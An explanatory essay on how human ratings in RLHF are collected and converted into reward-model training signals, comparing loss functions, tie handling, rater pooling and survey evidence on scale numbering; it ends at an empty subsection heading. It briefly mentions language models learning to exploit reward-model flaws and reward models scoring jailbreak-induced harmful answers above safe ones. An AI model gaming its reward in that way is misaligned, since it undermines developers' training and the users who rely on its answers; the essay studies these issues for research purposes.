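# How Human Raters and Reward Models Interpret the Same Rating Differently

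## How human ratings are collected and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Its best-known use is in chatbots. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Such a program can continue a question in many ways, but people would want only a few of them. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can rate an answer or say which of two is better, and they usually find this easier than writing the ideal answer themselves. So developers pay people to make these judgments, fit a second program to them, and use that program's scores to train the language model.

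The people are raters (annotators or labellers in much of the literature), and the second program is the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. A rater clicks "better" or a rating of 4. Before developers can train on that click, they have to turn it into a number, and in doing so they assume it has a definite meaning, which may not be what the rater meant.

### One prompt, two answers

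In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the method with an exchange from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

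Before such a judgment is used in training, the language model has usually learned to predict ordinary text and then to imitate good answers that people wrote. For the next stage, the developer stores the judgment as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, which leaves out most of the information in it. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also much longer and more cautious than the other one. The record does not show which of these qualities led the user to choose it, or whether the user thought it was excellent or merely less bad.

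The developer then fits the reward model, which is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. These numbers are meaningless at first. The fitting procedure takes the stored pair and adjusts the model slightly so that the number for the chosen answer rises relative to the number for the rejected one. It repeats this for many thousands of other pairs. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines how often people will prefer one answer to the other. If every answer to a prompt gained ten points, the predicted preferences would not change, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

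In the last stage, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, because the reward model has flaws and training can push the language model towards answers that exploit them. By this stage, the South African pair has slightly affected answers unrelated to South Africa.

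The reward model, rather than a person, judges the answers in that last stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human data. The reward model learned from their rankings on some 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. An error in converting clicks to numbers would affect every score in that stage. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they also need an assumption about what a comparison means.

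### Four ways of asking

Developers ask raters for judgments in different forms, called response formats. The simplest is the Likert rating, a score for one answer on a short ordered scale. OpenAI's rating screen for InstructGPT labeled the scale "Rating (1 = worst, 7 = best)" but did not explain what a 4 or a 5 meant. In a separate test, raters judged how plausibly one text continued another. The instructions for that test described points 1, 4 and 7 and said raters could use a 7 "pretty liberally", so a 7 did not mean the same thing on both scales. OpenAI kept its quality scores as side information and trained the reward model on rankings.

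In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia trained a reward model to predict raters' scores directly. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better answer would also get a clearly higher score.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater says only which of two answers is better. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible answers at each turn, and chose the one that was "more helpful and honest". For a second dataset, they used the same interface but tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so selecting an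 answer meant it was better in the first dataset and worse in the second.

Anthropic's raters chose from a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. If the two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems, the instructions told them to choose a button "towards the middle". Bai and colleagues then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the rest as wins of equal weight. Discarding the weakest preferences is reasonable, since it roughly matches what the instructions told raters to mean by them. But if a rater thought both answers were poor and pressed one button further out, that choice counted the same as the strongest preference. Even specialists can interpret the rule for discarding comparisons differently. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how laboratories document such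 data, describes it as excluding pairs unless the preferred answer is "considerably better", which is stricter than what Bai and colleagues wrote.

A graded comparison records how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in which raters had to pick one of two answers and then call it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". In training, a stronger grade required a wider gap between the two rewards. The weakest grade combines two cases, one where the rater thinks the answers are nearly equal and one where the rater doesn't know which is better, and the training objective uses the same gap for both.

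Nvidia's version, described by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, has seven options. Raters can choose "much better", "better" or "slightly better" in favor of either response, or "Neither response is valid". There is no option for a tie, because the aim was to keep raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Under the guidelines, raters should reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, and should prefer the shorter of two answers that are tied in every other respect. Some "slightly better" ratings therefore record a tie and a difference in length. In their written justifications, some raters stated that the two answers were equal, though they had no way to choose that as a rating.

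Guidelines can also tie the words to a scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later Nvidia dataset, uses "better" for a difference of 1 or 2 points in helpfulness and "much better" for a difference of at least 2. An answer that is two points ahead fits both descriptions, so two conscientious raters could choose different labels even if they agree on how helpful each answer is.

The last format is a ranking of several outputs. InstructGPT's raters sorted between four and nine answers to the same prompt into columns, which on the published screen run from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". OpenAI got a lot of data from each sitting by splitting every ranking into all its pairs, six for four answers and thirty-six for nine, and fitted the reward model to those pairs. However, a ranking doesn't record how much better one answer is than another, so first place may have beaten second narrowly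 or by a wide margin. The instructions also encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the training objective requires a winner and a loser in every pair.

### The mismatch, and what it is not

A mismatch is a systematic difference between what raters mean by a rating and the meaning the training objective assigns to it. For example, two people might eat at the same restaurant and both give it 4 out of 5. One saves 5s for the best meal of the year and means the 4 as high praise. The other gives a 5 whenever nothing goes wrong, and took off a point because the soup was bad. A website that averages their ratings treats them as if they liked the restaurant equally.

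A mismatch can arise even when everyone is careful. While InstructGPT's raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about". Raters who followed the first instruction exactly meant "more helpful" when they ranked one answer above another, so treating the resulting reward as a measure of overall quality misinterprets their rankings.

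Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between what raters mean by a rating and how the objective counts it. A tired rater may click on the wrong answer, and a careful rater torn between two close answers might choose differently an hour later. These errors fall in both directions, so they average out over many ratings. But if half the raters use a 4 as a complaint and the objective counts it as praise, another ten thousand ratings will make the estimate more precise without correcting the mismatch.

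A mismatch is also different from a real difference of taste. If one rater likes short answers and another likes thorough ones, their scores may differ even though they use the scale in exactly the same way. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. When Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2, they kept answers on which raters differed by up to two points, because such gaps can come from individual preference and not only from misunderstanding of the task. That is reasonable, but two people who think exactly the same of an answer may also score it differently because they have different thresholds, the points on a person's inner scale of quality at which a 2 becomes a 3 or a 3 becomes a 4.

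Some of the disagreement among HelpSteer2's raters may have come from misunderstanding the guidelines. Agreement about helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) after the team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. This is limited evidence, because over the same period the project also kept only the three closest ratings of each answer and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Those two steps would raise the figure whatever the cause of the disagreement.

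Finally, a reward model can fit its data badly. Meta's helpfulness model picked the answer that raters had preferred in 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", which is close to chance. Developers can measure this by checking the model's predictions against ratings they held back from training. A model can pass that check and still interpret ratings differently from the raters. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model for helpfulness was very well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two scores accurately predicted how often raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. Such a model has learned to predict raters' choices, but even a closer fit would not show what they meant by those choices.

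### Human ratings in 2026

Rewards now come from two sources besides human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of a human rater. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution. This works well for mathematics, or for checking that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but is less useful for judging the poem's quality.

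As of 2026, the balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown, Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. He adds that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and its collection methods. Many newcomers avoid human data because it is expensive and troublesome to buy. Buyers go through specialised vendors, who deliver the data in weekly batches, and Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one.

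System cards, which the leading laboratories publish to describe a model's training and safety, confirm that people are still involved. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists among its training data information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Its card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes that include "our grading during reinforcement learning", though "grading" could mean grading by people, models or automatic checks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has a section on crowd workers. These statements don't show which response formats raters use or how their responses are converted into numbers.

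Chat applications also collect ratings from ordinary users, by asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better. Lambert notes that whether such choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application. Arena, a public site that compares models by users' votes, has offered a tie button, which Nvidia's raters did not have.

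Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem either, because the model fills in the same kinds of form. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had people and language models label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. The people's labels shifted somewhat with the format. The models' labels matched theirs moderately well on which answer was better but poorly on how much better it was, so a developer who pools "much better" labels from both sources is probably combining labels that mean different things.

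## What each training objective assumes a rating means

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the ratings. Every loss contains an interpretation of those ratings, which can be found by working out which scores would make the loss smallest for a few ratings if the model could give the answers any scores. Suppose ten raters all click "significantly better", nine in favor of one answer and one in favor of the other. The gap between the two rewards is 1.8 under one loss that a large developer has used, and 5.1 under another.

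### Scores as measurements

Nvidia fitted a reward model to HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scores by regression. For a rating s and a predicted reward r, the loss is

(r − s)²

added up over all the ratings. The r that makes this total smallest is the mean of the ratings, so an answer that got a 2 and a 5 on a five-point scale should have a reward of 3.5. A mean lets a gain in one place make up for a loss in another, and that is only legitimate if the steps are equal: the improvement from 1 to 2 has to be as large as the one from 4 to 5. Raters who see only the numbers know that 5 is above 4, but nobody has told them by how much.

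Suppose two raters give answer A a 2 and a 5, and both give answer B a 3. A has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Now suppose the raters use 1 and 2 for answers that fail and 3, 4 and 5 for answers that succeed to varying degrees, so that the five ratings correspond to 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale of quality. A's ratings then become 1 and 8, with a mean of 4.5, while B's both become 6. B is clearly better, although the raters gave the same ratings and the categories are in the same order.

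Recoding can reverse only some pairs of means. If A has at least as many ratings as B at or above every point on the scale, A's mean is never lower than B's, whatever the spacing between categories. In the example, A leads in ratings of 4 or more (one against none) and B leads in ratings of 3 or more (two against one), so which mean is higher depends on the spacing. The pairs that can reverse are those where one answer divides the raters and the other gets middling scores from everyone.

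Regression also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 0.4 and answer B has 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lenient rater whose thresholds for ratings 2 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives A a 4. A severe rater whose thresholds are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives B a 3. A gets the higher rating even though it is the worse answer, and both raters have judged correctly by their own standards.

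If the lenient and severe raters had each scored both answers, the lenient rater would have given A a 4 and B a 5, and the severe rater a 2 and a 3, so both would have put B one point ahead. Differences in severity therefore distort comparisons when different people score the answers being compared. HelpSteer2's raters scored both answers to a prompt, which partly protects comparisons between those answers. A prompt that went to lenient raters will still get higher rewards than one that went to severe raters, though if the developer assigns prompts at random, this only adds noise.

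A developer can avoid assuming equal steps between ratings by training the reward model to predict a category instead of a number. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that does this as a side task. For example, raters grade each answer's truthfulness as having a major issue, a minor issue or no issue, and the model learns to predict which one they chose. The categories for length are "too verbose", "too short" and "just right", which wouldn't make sense as 1, 2 and 3 on a scale. Raters still all have to mean the same thing by a minor issue.

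### Choices as frequencies

The Bradley–Terry model needs no scores from raters. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The model assumes that

P(a rater chooses A over B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. The loss for each choice is −ln σ(d), with d now the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's.

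If nine of ten raters choose A, the total loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.9, so the fitted gap d is ln 9, or about 2.2, however strongly the nine feel. Suppose B is a copy of A with one word misspelled. Nearly everyone who notices will choose A, and nearly all of them will consider the difference trivial, but the fitted gap will be 2.2 or more. Now suppose A gives the right dose of a drug and B a dangerous one, and the raters have no medical training. They might favor A by only six to four, which gives a gap of about 0.4. Training with this loss assumes that the more consistently raters choose one answer over another, the better that answer is by comparison.

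There are conditions under which this is reasonable, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell them out. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever answer then seems higher. The difference between a rater's biases on two answers varies according to a logistic curve, and this curve has the same width for every pair of answers. If all that holds, raters' biases will often overturn a small difference in value and rarely overturn a large one, so a lopsided vote does indicate a large difference. The equal width is the hardest part to believe. Raters' biases hardly vary over a misspelling, and they vary a great deal over an unfamiliar medical question. (Bradley–Terry also leaves open which quantity raters compare, such as what a course of action has earned so far,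 its partial return, or how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, its regret.)

Most pairs never receive ten votes. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling, where a given answer usually appears in one comparison, with the public chatbot arena, where 130 models had shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With a single click, no gap d between the two scores minimizes the loss, because −ln σ(d) keeps falling as d grows. In practice, the gap stays limited because the reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, so opposite choices on other pairs reduce it. The "nine of ten" is therefore a frequency over pairs that the model treats as similar, and those pairs were usually judged by different raters. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards approach the true ones, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate, but their proof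 assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Comparisons remove differences in rater severity. The lenient and severe raters above both prefer B, and a loss that uses only their choices doesn't depend on their thresholds. Comparisons help less when A gets a 2 and a 5 and B gets two 3s. If the first rater gave A the 2 and the second gave it the 5, the first prefers B and the second prefers A. Each answer then wins one vote, and the gap between them is zero, whatever the categories are worth.

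### Rankings split into pairs

For InstructGPT's rankings, OpenAI applied the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × the sum of ln σ(d) over the pairs

where d is again the higher-placed answer's reward minus the lower-placed one's. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a ranking of nine answers from outweighing a ranking of four.

Splitting a ranking into pairs assumes that a rater who saw only two of the answers would have put them in the same order. It also treats the pairs as separate judgments, which they can't be. Three separate comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can't be circular, so once a rater has placed A above B and B above C, the third comparison contains no new judgment.

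Splitting a ranking into pairs may do little harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) mentions the Plackett–Luce model as an alternative for ranked answers. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If raters rank this way, one answer places above another as often as Bradley–Terry predicts. Splitting the ranking then gives the right score gaps on average and only overstates the amount of evidence.

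A rater ranking seven answers might pick out the best and the worst with care and leave the other five in arbitrary order. Pairs among those five make up ten of the 21 pairs, and each counts as much in training as the pair of best and worst. If the order of the five is random, the wins in these pairs cancel out over many rankings. But if the rater leaves the five answers in the order in which they first appeared, and one model's answers tend to appear first, the wins will favor that model.

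### Three ways to count "slightly better"

Graded comparisons let raters mark a response as "slightly better" when the difference is as small as a misspelling, and the loss can take that grade into account. Developers have incorporated these grades in at least three ways, based on different interpretations of what the labels mean.

Meta's way was a margin. *Llama 2* gives the loss as

−ln σ(d − m)

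where m depends on the grade. Meta tried two sets of margins. One was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and the other was a third of that size. A margin works like a handicap in a race: the chosen answer starts m points behind. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 counts as no lead at all, and the loss keeps pushing the gap wider from there.

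Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss for Nvidia's data,

−m ln σ(d)

with m equal to 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". They compare this to showing the model the stronger pairs several times over. One click of "much better" has the weight of three clicks of "slightly better", so if three raters find A slightly better and one finds B much better, the two sides balance and the gap is zero. Plain Bradley–Terry would make it ln 3, or 1.1, in favor of A. In practice Nvidia averages the raters' grades for each pair first, so the weights set one pair against another rather than one rater against another.

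Apple used the same four grades as Meta but turned them into soft labels. Each grade gets a target probability p, and the loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

Apple set p at 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". This loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, so each grade corresponds to a specific gap, d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The gaps are about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, respectively.

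Those figures look much like Meta's 3, 2, 1 and 0, but they do a different job. Apple's 2.9 is a target, and a model that puts "significantly better" answers 4 points apart is penalized for overshooting. Meta's 3 is a starting line. The difference shows up if ten raters compare A and B, nine choose A, one chooses B, and all ten click the same grade. The gap that each loss then favors is:

| Grade all ten raters click | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin (3, 2, 1, 0) | Scaled (3, 2, 1) | Soft labels |
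|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly better" or "much better" | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| "Better" | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| "Slightly better" | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| "Negligibly better" | 2.2 | 2.2 | no such grade | 0.5 |

The scaled loss gives the same gap in every row because a weight that applies to all ten votes cancels out. It therefore doesn't change the gap for the misspelling if everyone agrees that the difference is slight. The margin is worse because it widens the gap for "slightly better" beyond what plain Bradley–Terry would give, and only the soft labels narrow it.

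Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that none of the three is based on a model of how people choose a grade, and that developers pick the numbers by hand. The objection is fair for the margin but a little less fair for the soft labels, which do suggest a model. They take one rater's "significantly better" to mean that 95 in 100 raters would choose the same answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) states an assumption of this kind openly, calls it the "wisdom of the crowd", and recommends that guidelines attach a figure such as 70% to "slightly better". If raters saw that figure, their definition would at least match the one in the loss. Without it, a rater who loves a joke that half the public would hate may well click "significantly better", and the soft label will treat this as near-unanimous agreement.

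Benchmarks haven't shown which interpretation is right. Apple found that soft labels worked better than Meta's margin. Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss beat the margin by 92.7 to 91.5 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 with each of these three losses, and each loss did best on RewardBench with one of the models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that plain Bradley–Terry did best of the losses it tried. When Meta tripled every margin, average accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.9%. These tests check only which answer gets the higher score, so accuracy can barely change even when a developer triples the score gap that "significantly better" stands for.

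### What a tie is taken to mean

Suppose three of ten raters choose A, one chooses B, and six call it a tie. The developer can drop the ties, which leaves three votes to one and a gap of 1.1, or count each tie as half a vote for each side, which makes it six to four and a gap of 0.4. If there were 96 ties instead of six, dropping them would still give a gap of 1.1, but splitting them would give 0.04.

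Dropping assumes that the undecided raters would have split in the same way as the decided ones. This suits a rater who pressed the tie button for lack of the knowledge to judge. Halving assumes that the answers are equally good. It is the same as a soft label of 0.5, and it actively pulls the two rewards together, which suits a rater who read both answers closely and found nothing between them. If the tie meant that both answers were terrible, halving gets the gap about right and loses the more important fact. So the right treatment depends on why the rater called it a tie, and a single tie button doesn't record that. (Statistical models that give ties a probability of their own face the same question.)

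Removing the tie button, as Meta and Nvidia did, makes raters break ties themselves. If undecided raters choose at random, their votes cancel out over many pairs, which has the same effect as counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. If they follow a habit, the effect depends on what the habit is based on. In Nvidia's data, raters called the second answer slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favor what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. A habit of favoring the second answer is mostly harmless if the order is random, because the reward model scores each answer alone, without information about its position. Nvidia's rule of choosing the shorter of two tied answers is more of a problem, because length is visible in the answer itself, so the reward model will learn to prefer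 shorter answers even though raters were only using length to break ties.

Nvidia also created ties after collecting the ratings. It averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, rounded the result, and dropped every pair that came to zero, 22% of the total. For example, if two raters find the first answer slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. Nvidia's stated reason is that such pairs indicate low confidence and could add noise. But Bradley–Terry relies on split votes like these to learn that a gap is small. Without them, the remaining votes are more one-sided than the full set, and the fitted gaps will tend to be too wide.

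A developer cannot safely assume that two answers with the same individual score are tied. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness score, raters who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. How to treat near-ties matters more as models improve. Over Meta's 14 batches of data, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply because the newer models more often produced two good answers.

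### Pooling raters who differ

The examples so far have treated raters as wanting the same thing. When they don't, and the reward model can't tell them apart, training combines their preferences according to a well-known voting rule, the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and their private reading of the instructions, since two people who understand "better" differently are in effect answering different questions.

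A Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that an answer beats another drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose five raters rank three answers to a risky question. A is detailed and has no warnings, B is detailed with warnings, and C is a refusal. Three raters take "better" to mean "more direct" and rank them A, B, C. The other two object most to the missing warnings and rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. The fitted reward model therefore scores B highest, about 0.3 above A, and predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A.

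Without C in the data, A comes out ahead of B by 0.4, even though no rater has changed their opinion of A or B. Comparisons with C, which all five raters ranked below B, had raised B's score. In training, the answers compared are the ones the language model happened to produce, so a batch with many refusals can change the order of two answers that aren't refusals.

Borda counts also reward tactical voting, where raters' clicks don't reflect their actual preferences. If the three raters who favor A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

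The count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters come from richer families and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average, but four in five raters vote against it, so the fitted reward is ln 4, or about 1.4, higher for leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average would be negative, but the votes would be the same. So no method that uses only the votes can get both cases right, and the paper proves this in general.

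Comparisons keep only the order from a rater's scale. This removes differences in severity between raters, but also information about how strongly each rater feels. Ratings could in principle preserve that information, since regression recovers the average value, but only if the steps between ratings are equal and raters share the same thresholds. Even then, a student who badly needs the grant can't give more than a 5.

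Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of average value if hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, as independent random noise of the same shape would. Tiredness might come close to meeting this condition, but a disagreement about whether warnings matter does not meet it, because it affects only answers where warnings are an issue.

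They also trained reward models on Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two meanings of "better" were known. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The one trained on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both sets together gave 25.1%, a compromise that no rater had requested and no guideline had specified.

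Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more optimistic in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They study the ratio between the best average value that any model could give users and the average value users get from a model trained by RLHF. Earlier work had shown that this ratio can grow exponentially with β, which measures how sharply each user's choices follow their own values. Oko and colleagues attribute this growth to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the language model gives at the start of training. When the two match, the ratio grows only in proportion to β, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that each user chooses according to Bradley–Terry, so people who care more choose more consistently and their votes contain some information about how strongly they care. In the Pell Grant example, every vote is certain,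 so that information is missing.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They point out that a developer uses a reward model to find better answers, and putting answers in the right order may be enough for that. Two reward functions that rank answers in the same order have the same best answer, even if the gaps between their scores differ. On this view, the gap of 2.2 for a misspelling hardly matters, because the answer without the misspelling is still the better one.

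The reply works when developers use the rewards only to pick the highest-scoring answer. Meta trained the first few versions of *Llama 2*'s chat model by rejection sampling alone. It generated several answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the language model to imitate it. Tripling all the rewards would not have changed which answers it kept. Some evidence also suggests that reward models trained on comparisons rank answers in broadly the right order. *Llama 2* reports that the average reward rose with the scores that people gave the same answers on a seven-point scale.

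Later versions added reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap between rewards matters. Liu and colleagues use τ for the weight of the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and τ is 1, a gap of 2.9 raises the better one to 95%, while a gap of 0.6 raises it to only 65%. If τ is 0.1, both gaps raise it above 99%. The size of the gap therefore matters less when the penalty is weak, and Meta's was weak, at 0.01 or less on rescaled rewards. But Meta also stopped after 200 to 400 rounds of training, and the size of the gaps affects how far a model gets by then.

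Apple's algorithm takes several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the others, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 6, the middle one is 2 points below the mean of the other two, and training makes it less likely. If the rewards are 0, 5 and 6, the order is the same, but the middle one is 2 points above the mean of the other two, and training makes it more likely.

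The sizes of the gaps between ratings matter even more because a language model learns habits that affect thousands of prompts at once, such as guessing when it is unsure, rather than choosing each answer separately. Suppose guessing earns a 2 on half the prompts and a 5 on the other half, while admitting uncertainty earns a 3 on all of them. Training on the average reward favors guessing, which averages 3.5. But if the true values of ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8, guessing averages 4.5 and admitting uncertainty averages 6, so training should favor admitting uncertainty. This is the same reversal of means as before, but across prompts instead of raters, and it occurs even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly.

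The defense also requires the order of the answers to be correct. It holds when every rater stretches the scale in the same way, but not when a lenient rater's 4 is compared with a severe rater's 3, or when the easy wins put B above A. In those cases the reward model ranks the wrong answer first, and even rejection sampling will keep it.

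## Survey experiments on how people read response scales

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, which *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) describes. A person interprets the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment, and chooses the response option that fits it. For example, a rater scoring the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer about a painkiller might decide whether "helpful" includes warnings the user didn't ask for, recall what they know about the drug, judge the answer, and choose a 3 rather than a 4.

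A rater who misremembers the safe dose and gives a 3 is honestly reporting a mistaken judgment. A mismatch arises if the rater understands the question differently from the developer, or if two raters express the same judgment with different numbers. People can also skip the recall and judgment and click something that looks reasonable. Survey researchers have looked for all of these problems, mostly by giving similar groups of people the same question in two forms and comparing the answers.

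### Numbers that change the meaning of words

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Each person answered on an eleven-point ladder that ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for 480 people and from −5 to +5 for the other 552. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of the first group chose one of the bottom six points, compared with 13% of the second. The middle point was chosen by 20% of people when it was numbered 5 and by 9% when it was numbered 0. When both ladders were coded from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

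People were randomly assigned to one of the two scales, so the groups are very unlikely to have differed that much in how successful their lives had been. Schwarz and colleagues thought it more likely that the numbers changed the meaning of the words than that people simply disliked giving themselves a negative number. "Not at all successful" means having no particular successes when it appears next to a 0, but it means having failed when it appears next to a −5, and few people think they have failed.

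They gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire to distinguish between the two explanations. Half rated their own success and half rated their parents'. Negative numbers on the scale raised the average rating from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students themselves and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents, and the two increases did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the vanity explanation, although people may be protective of their parents too.

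A third experiment, with only 22 students, tested how people read someone else's rating. The students saw that a man had rated his satisfaction with his health one point above the bottom of the scale, and guessed how often he had been to the doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits on average when his rating was a 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 when it was a −4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Like the people who gave the ratings, these readers took the numbering into account. A training objective can't interpret the numbering this way. If a developer subtracted 2 from every HelpSteer2 score after collecting them, a reward model trained by regression would give rewards that were 2 lower and otherwise the same. But if the raters' screen had run from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 4, the raters might have chosen different points on the scale.

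Negative numbers can also push ratings down. Bottoni and Aizpurua analyzed a similar experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Asked about the impact on people in the world, 82% chose a point below the middle when the scale ran from −5 to +5, compared with 71% when it ran from 0 to 10. The differences in averages were small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but they were in the same direction on all five questions.

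Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the effect depends on the topic, and that people used the negative numbers to signal how serious they thought the problem was. Another possible explanation is that people see a zero with negative numbers below it as the border between good and bad, so those who lean one way choose a number on that side. This fits both experiments, in which fewer people chose the midpoint when it was a zero. If so, no single correction would make ratings from the two scales comparable, because the shift depends on what people already think of what they are rating.

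The effect doesn't depend on seeing the scale either. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994) describes a survey in which people in Mannheim and Heidelberg rated six politicians, 299 by telephone and 138 by mail. All six were rated more favorably on the scale with negative numbers, and the effect was the same by telephone as by mail. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a Pew Research Center experiment in which just changing a scale from 0–6 to 1–7 made fewer people place themselves in the political middle.

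### Spacing, order and position

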